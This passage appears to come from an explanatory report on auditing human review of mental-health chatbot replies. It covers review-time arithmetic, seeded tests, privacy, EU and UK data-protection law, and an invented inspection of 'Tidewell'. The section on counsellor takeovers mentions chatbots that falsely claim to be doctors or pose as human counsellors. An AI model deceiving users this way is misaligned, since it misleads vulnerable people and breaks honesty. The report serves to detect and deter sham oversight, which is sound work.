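People read ordinary English prose silently at roughly four words a second, so 11 seconds is enough for about 44 words. That might cover a short draft reply, but not also the message it answers and enough of the earlier conversation to know about Joan's sleep and her sister. If a proper review takes 30 seconds, the team can do at most 14,400 a day and would need 56 reviewers to do 40,000.

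The health insurer Cigna provides a precedent. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims where the test didn't match an approved diagnosis, and a doctor signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor said that refusing 50 claims took about ten seconds.

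Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine tests and didn't deny anyone care, because the review came after treatment. That defends using a quick check for such claims, but it doesn't show that a doctor read each file. A chatbot company could make a similar defence with some justification, since most of its replies are harmless. Whether the defence should succeed depends on what the law required or the company promised. If a clinic told patients that a therapist reads every reply, it can't excuse unread replies by saying that most didn't need a therapist.

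The calculation can prove that reviewers didn't read the messages, but even 60 seconds per message doesn't prove that they did, because a reviewer may have left the window open and walked away. A company that knows about the test could also add a random delay to its automatic approvals, or put people on the rota who never review anything.

The spread of review times is more useful than the average. A person who is reading the messages spends longer on long or difficult ones and takes breaks. Fifty approvals in the same second mean that someone approved them in bulk. The inspector should also calculate the time per message for each hour of the day, because a figure for the whole day can hide a lack of reviewers at night.

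A regulator could also check how often reviewers change drafts. Wen's psychologists frequently rewrote the drafts for highly stressed messages, so a team that approves every draft unchanged for a month may not be reviewing them. But if a regulator set a minimum editing rate, reviewers could meet it with trivial edits, such as changing "I'm sorry" to "I am sorry".

### Seeded test cases

Seeded test cases can show whether reviewers catch dangerous messages, but the strength of a clean result depends on the number of tests. As with Grow's software, it takes about 300 tests without a miss to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, because a service that misses 1% of dangerous cases would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). With 30 tests, a service that misses 10% of dangerous cases would still get a perfect score about 4% of the time. The table gives the chance of a perfect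 score for several miss rates, assuming the tests are independent.

| True miss rate | No misses in 30 tests | No misses in 100 tests | No misses in 300 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 86% | 61% | 22% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A regulator should estimate the reviewers' miss rate, publish it and require improvement if it is too high, rather than require them to catch all 300 dangerous test cases. Even a very good service that misses only one dangerous case in 200 would fail that test 78% of the time, and research on vigilance suggests that real reviewers miss far more. If reviewers miss 60 of 300, the true rate is probably between 16% and 25%, which is precise enough to act on.

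Running more tests can also help find individual reviewers who aren't doing their job. Suppose 19 of a company's 20 reviewers are perfect and the other approves everything unread. If 300 tests were randomly assigned, that reviewer would get about 15 and miss them all. With only 30 tests, there is a 21% chance that the reviewer would get none.

Inspectors can run the tests by posing as users. This checks the whole service, including the software that decides whether a person sees the conversation, but it may not test the reviewer. If the inspector writes something like Joan's 11.20 message and the chatbot's draft already asks about suicide, the inspector will get the right reply even if the reviewer approved it unread. To test reviewers, the inspector has to put a bad draft into their queue, which requires the company's help.

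The company then knows a test is under way and could have its best clinicians handle the queue that week. Even without a warning, software might detect test accounts because they are new, have no history and raise suicide immediately. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and reduced emissions until the test ended. Inspectors can make detection harder by opening accounts months ahead, using them for recipes and job applications as Sophie Rottenberg did, and spreading the tests over several weeks and all hours. They can also have the company build a reusable tool for inserting drafts, which inspectors can then use without notice.

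Psychiatrists disagree about many replies, so a panel of clinicians should judge each script beforehand and discard any on which they differ. The remaining cases will be mostly clear, and reviewers will encounter danger more often during testing than usual, so they will probably miss hints like Joan's more often in ordinary work than in the tests.

Tests also take up time that reviewers could spend on real users in trouble. If each case takes ten minutes, 300 tests take 50 hours. Inspectors would need to limit the number of tests on any one night and have a way to call off a test before anyone sends the police to an invented address. For the same reason, they should test the company's handover to 988 only by arrangement with 988.

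### Whether a "human" reply came from a human

When a company says that a counsellor has taken over a conversation, the counsellor could be a second chatbot using a human name. Asking it whether it is human won't help, because the chatbot characters White describes readily claimed to be doctors. AI-text detectors also provide weak evidence, especially for messages of a sentence or two.

Reply speed can reveal a chatbot. Most people type around 40 words a minute, so a person can't have typed a 120-word reply that arrives eight seconds after the question. A person may have sent it from a template, though, and a company can easily program a chatbot to wait.

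Inspectors who visit are much harder to fool. One inspector sits beside a counsellor while another writes in as a user from somewhere else. The message should appear on the counsellor's screen, and the first inspector can watch the counsellor type the answer. For staff who work from home, an unannounced video call with a shared screen would work nearly as well. The visit has to be unannounced too, or the company could hire counsellors just for that day.

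The inspector can also check the company's records of language model use. Suppose the models wrote 50,000 replies in a week, but of the replies it sent, the company labelled only 40,000 as the chatbot's and the rest as human. Some of the other 10,000 model-written replies may be unsent drafts or replies that reviewers rejected, and the company should be able to say which.

A counsellor who is present but sends AI drafts, as Koko's supporters did, falls between these cases. The log should distinguish messages a person wrote, drafts a person changed and drafts a person sent unchanged. A company shouldn't call sending an unchanged draft a takeover, because the chatbot still wrote the message.

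### How to audit without exposing intimate conversations

Inspectors can do most of this without reading anything a user wrote. The log contains employees' names and times, the staffing calculation uses only counts, and the users in seeded conversations are fictional. Protecting users' privacy is therefore a poor excuse for withholding this material from inspectors.

A regulator needs real conversations to find out how many dangerous ones the software never flagged and whether the test scripts resemble what users write. A small random sample is enough to begin with. Clinicians bound by confidentiality could read the sample on the company's computers, with names and places removed and copying disabled, and take away only their ratings.

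Removing names doesn't always hide who a user is. A colleague would recognize Joan from a conversation about an estranged sister, a payroll office with a new computer system, and a manager who blames people for the system's errors. Asking users for permission would respect their wishes but could bias the sample, since people with the most to hide would presumably refuse most often. A reasonable compromise is to tell users when they sign up that an outside clinician may read a few conversations, let them opt out, and report how many do.

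Conversations kept for inspectors could be sold if the company fails. When Character.AI's owner went bankrupt, 40 attorneys general asked for consumer protections in any sale (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company held private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, some of them with children. Requiring companies to store every conversation for years would put more of this material up for sale. A regulator could instead require them to keep the log for several years and the text of conversations only briefly. If a user deletes a conversation, its log entry can stay, without the user's name, so that an inspector can still see that someone reviewed the conversation.

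The law may also restrict what inspectors see. In Illinois, communications between therapist and client are confidential except where the state's mental health confidentiality law requires disclosure, so inspectors would need clear authority to read them. California keeps all personal information out of its yearly reports.

### What data-protection law counts as human involvement

A similar question has come up for years in European data-protection law. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, so companies have a reason to claim that a human took part.

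Under the guidelines that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These requirements match power, competence and information, three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight. The guidelines don't list the fourth, time, separately, but someone with 11 seconds can hardly consider all the relevant data.

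Courts have applied this test to actual reviewers. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard from drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. The court wasn't convinced that the employees' role had been much more than symbolic, and ruled for the drivers on this point. Uber had to show that the review was real, whereas in Illinois the burden of proof would fall on an official.

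The EU's highest court went further the same year in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, if reviewers almost always follow a chatbot's red or green label, the label may itself count as an automated decision, even though a person clicks the button.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and it lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The UK is also more permissive than the EU, generally allowing companies to make significant decisions by software alone if people can find out about the decision, challenge it and have a human review it. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive information such as health data, which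 would usually include messages about suicidal thoughts.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Where the human test comes from | The word "solely" in Article 22, as authorities and courts interpret it | The statute itself, which refers to "meaningful human involvement" |
| Significant decisions by software alone | Forbidden, with exceptions | Generally allowed with safeguards; restricted for sensitive data |
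| Highest fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Both tests apply to decisions, and it is hard to call each sentence from a chatbot a decision about Joan. Closing her account might qualify, and so might telling her sister that Joan had talked about suicide. The warm reply at 11.20 probably wouldn't, although it could matter more to her than either. Data-protection authorities are therefore better placed to check the people who handle flags and escalations than those who approve replies. Where the law does apply, these authorities have powers that most chatbot regulators lack, including the power to enter premises, access the data, and impose fines large enough to matter to OpenAI.

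### A sample inspection

Tidewell is an invented company that supplies a support chatbot to clinics. It tells them that a licensed therapist approves every reply before the client sees it, as state law requires. It has 24 reviewers, 16 of whom work a six-hour shift on any given day. The regulator has received fingerprints of Tidewell's logs for six months, and nobody has complained.

Two inspectors begin by asking for a week's logs and confirm that they match the fingerprints. In every line, the approval comes before the reply, as it should. The inspectors then look up the 24 licence numbers. One licence has expired, and another belongs to a therapist who says she left Tidewell in the spring. Someone has been approving messages under her name since then, but payroll has no record of paying her during that time.

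The inspectors next calculate how much time reviewers have for each reply. Tidewell sends about 12,000 replies a day, and 16 reviewers working six hours each have 345,600 seconds in total, or about 29 seconds per reply, which is tight but believable. The inspectors then separate the night shift from the rest of the day. From 4 a.m. to 10 p.m., 15 reviewers handle 9,600 replies and have about 34 seconds for each. From 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., one reviewer handles 2,400 and has nine seconds for each. Many of the night approvals are also recorded in groups of 40 or 50 at the same time.

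Over the following month, the inspectors use Tidewell's testing tool to put 300 bad drafts into the queue without notice. Each is a reply to a client who may be suicidal, and none includes a question about suicide. A panel of clinicians has already agreed that no reviewer should approve any of them.

| Shift | Bad drafts inserted | Bad drafts approved | Miss rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
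| 4 a.m. to 10 p.m. | 240 | 24 | 10% (7% to 14%) |
| 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 60 | 33 | 55% (42% to 67%) |
| All hours | 300 | 57 | 19% (15% to 24%) |

An inspector arrives at the office unannounced at 1 a.m. on a Wednesday. The night reviewer is a qualified, conscientious social worker, and her software has an "approve all" button. She explains that when the queue passes 50, clients start to complain about the wait and her manager messages her. She reads whatever the software has marked red and approves the rest together. When she takes a break, a script clears the queue using the login of the therapist who left.

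Tidewell's managers reply that the software marks the dangerous messages, so the social worker reads the ones that matter. The inspectors check this against their tests. The software had marked 27 of the 60 night cases red, and she stopped all of those. She never read the other 33, which it had marked green. The drafts she let through all answered clients who had hinted, as Joan did at 11.20.

The regulator fines Tidewell for the script and the false claim to clinics, and orders it to remove the button. Spending 30 seconds on each night reply would take 20 hours of work in a six-hour shift, so Tidewell needs four reviewers at night instead of one. It can hire three more or shut the chatbot down at ten each night. If it hires them, the inspectors will insert another 300 bad drafts, all at night.
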